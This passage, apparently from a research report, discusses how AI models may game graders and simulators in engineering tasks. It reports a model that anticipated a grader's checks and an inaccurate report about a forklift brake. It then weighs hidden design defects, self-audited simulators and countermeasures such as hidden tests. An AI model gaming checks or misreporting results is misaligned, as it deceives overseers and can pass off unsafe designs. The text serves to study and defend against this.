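The closest evidence comes from models that tried to predict what a grader would check. Aggarwal and Welleck describe a fish-filleting task in which the skeleton had to go into a separate pan from the fillets. Claude Opus 5.5 expected the grader to check only for the skeleton, so it put the whole uncut fish into the skeleton's pan, hoping for partial credit. The grader also measured where the fillet meat was and gave no reward. In another task, GPT-6 Astra reported that a brake had stopped a forklift, but the forklift had reversed into a wall. This could have been an honest mistake.

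These examples show that current models sometimes reason about what a check will measure, and tests on computing tasks show that some models cheat. This evidence doesn't show that a model has hidden a defect in an engineering design, or how often it would succeed if it tried. A low number of detected attempts would not show that hidden defects are rare, because a successful attempt would look like a good design. A better experiment would ask a model to produce flawed designs that pass a known set of checks, then count how many of those designs independent engineers and physical tests catch.

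The problem becomes harder when AI also writes or repairs the simulator. In Aggarwal and Welleck's project, the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, built and audited the simulations, so the audit could miss errors the model made while building them. *RoboBuilder* limited this risk when it let agents correct their own copy of the simulator after a failed build. An agent could change at most two parameters, add one new parameter and write 150 lines of code, and the change counted only if the failed robot then also failed in simulation. This rule prevents an agent from changing the simulator so that the failed design passes, but a correction could still make another design look better, because nobody checked the corrections against other filmed runs.

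An AI that knowingly exploits simulator errors has a harder task if engineers hide part of the testing from it. They could choose the perturbations after the design is final, or use a second simulator that the AI has never seen. They could also measure the important material properties themselves. A physical test adds evidence that no simulator can, but an AI that knows the test conditions could still produce a design that fails only under other conditions.
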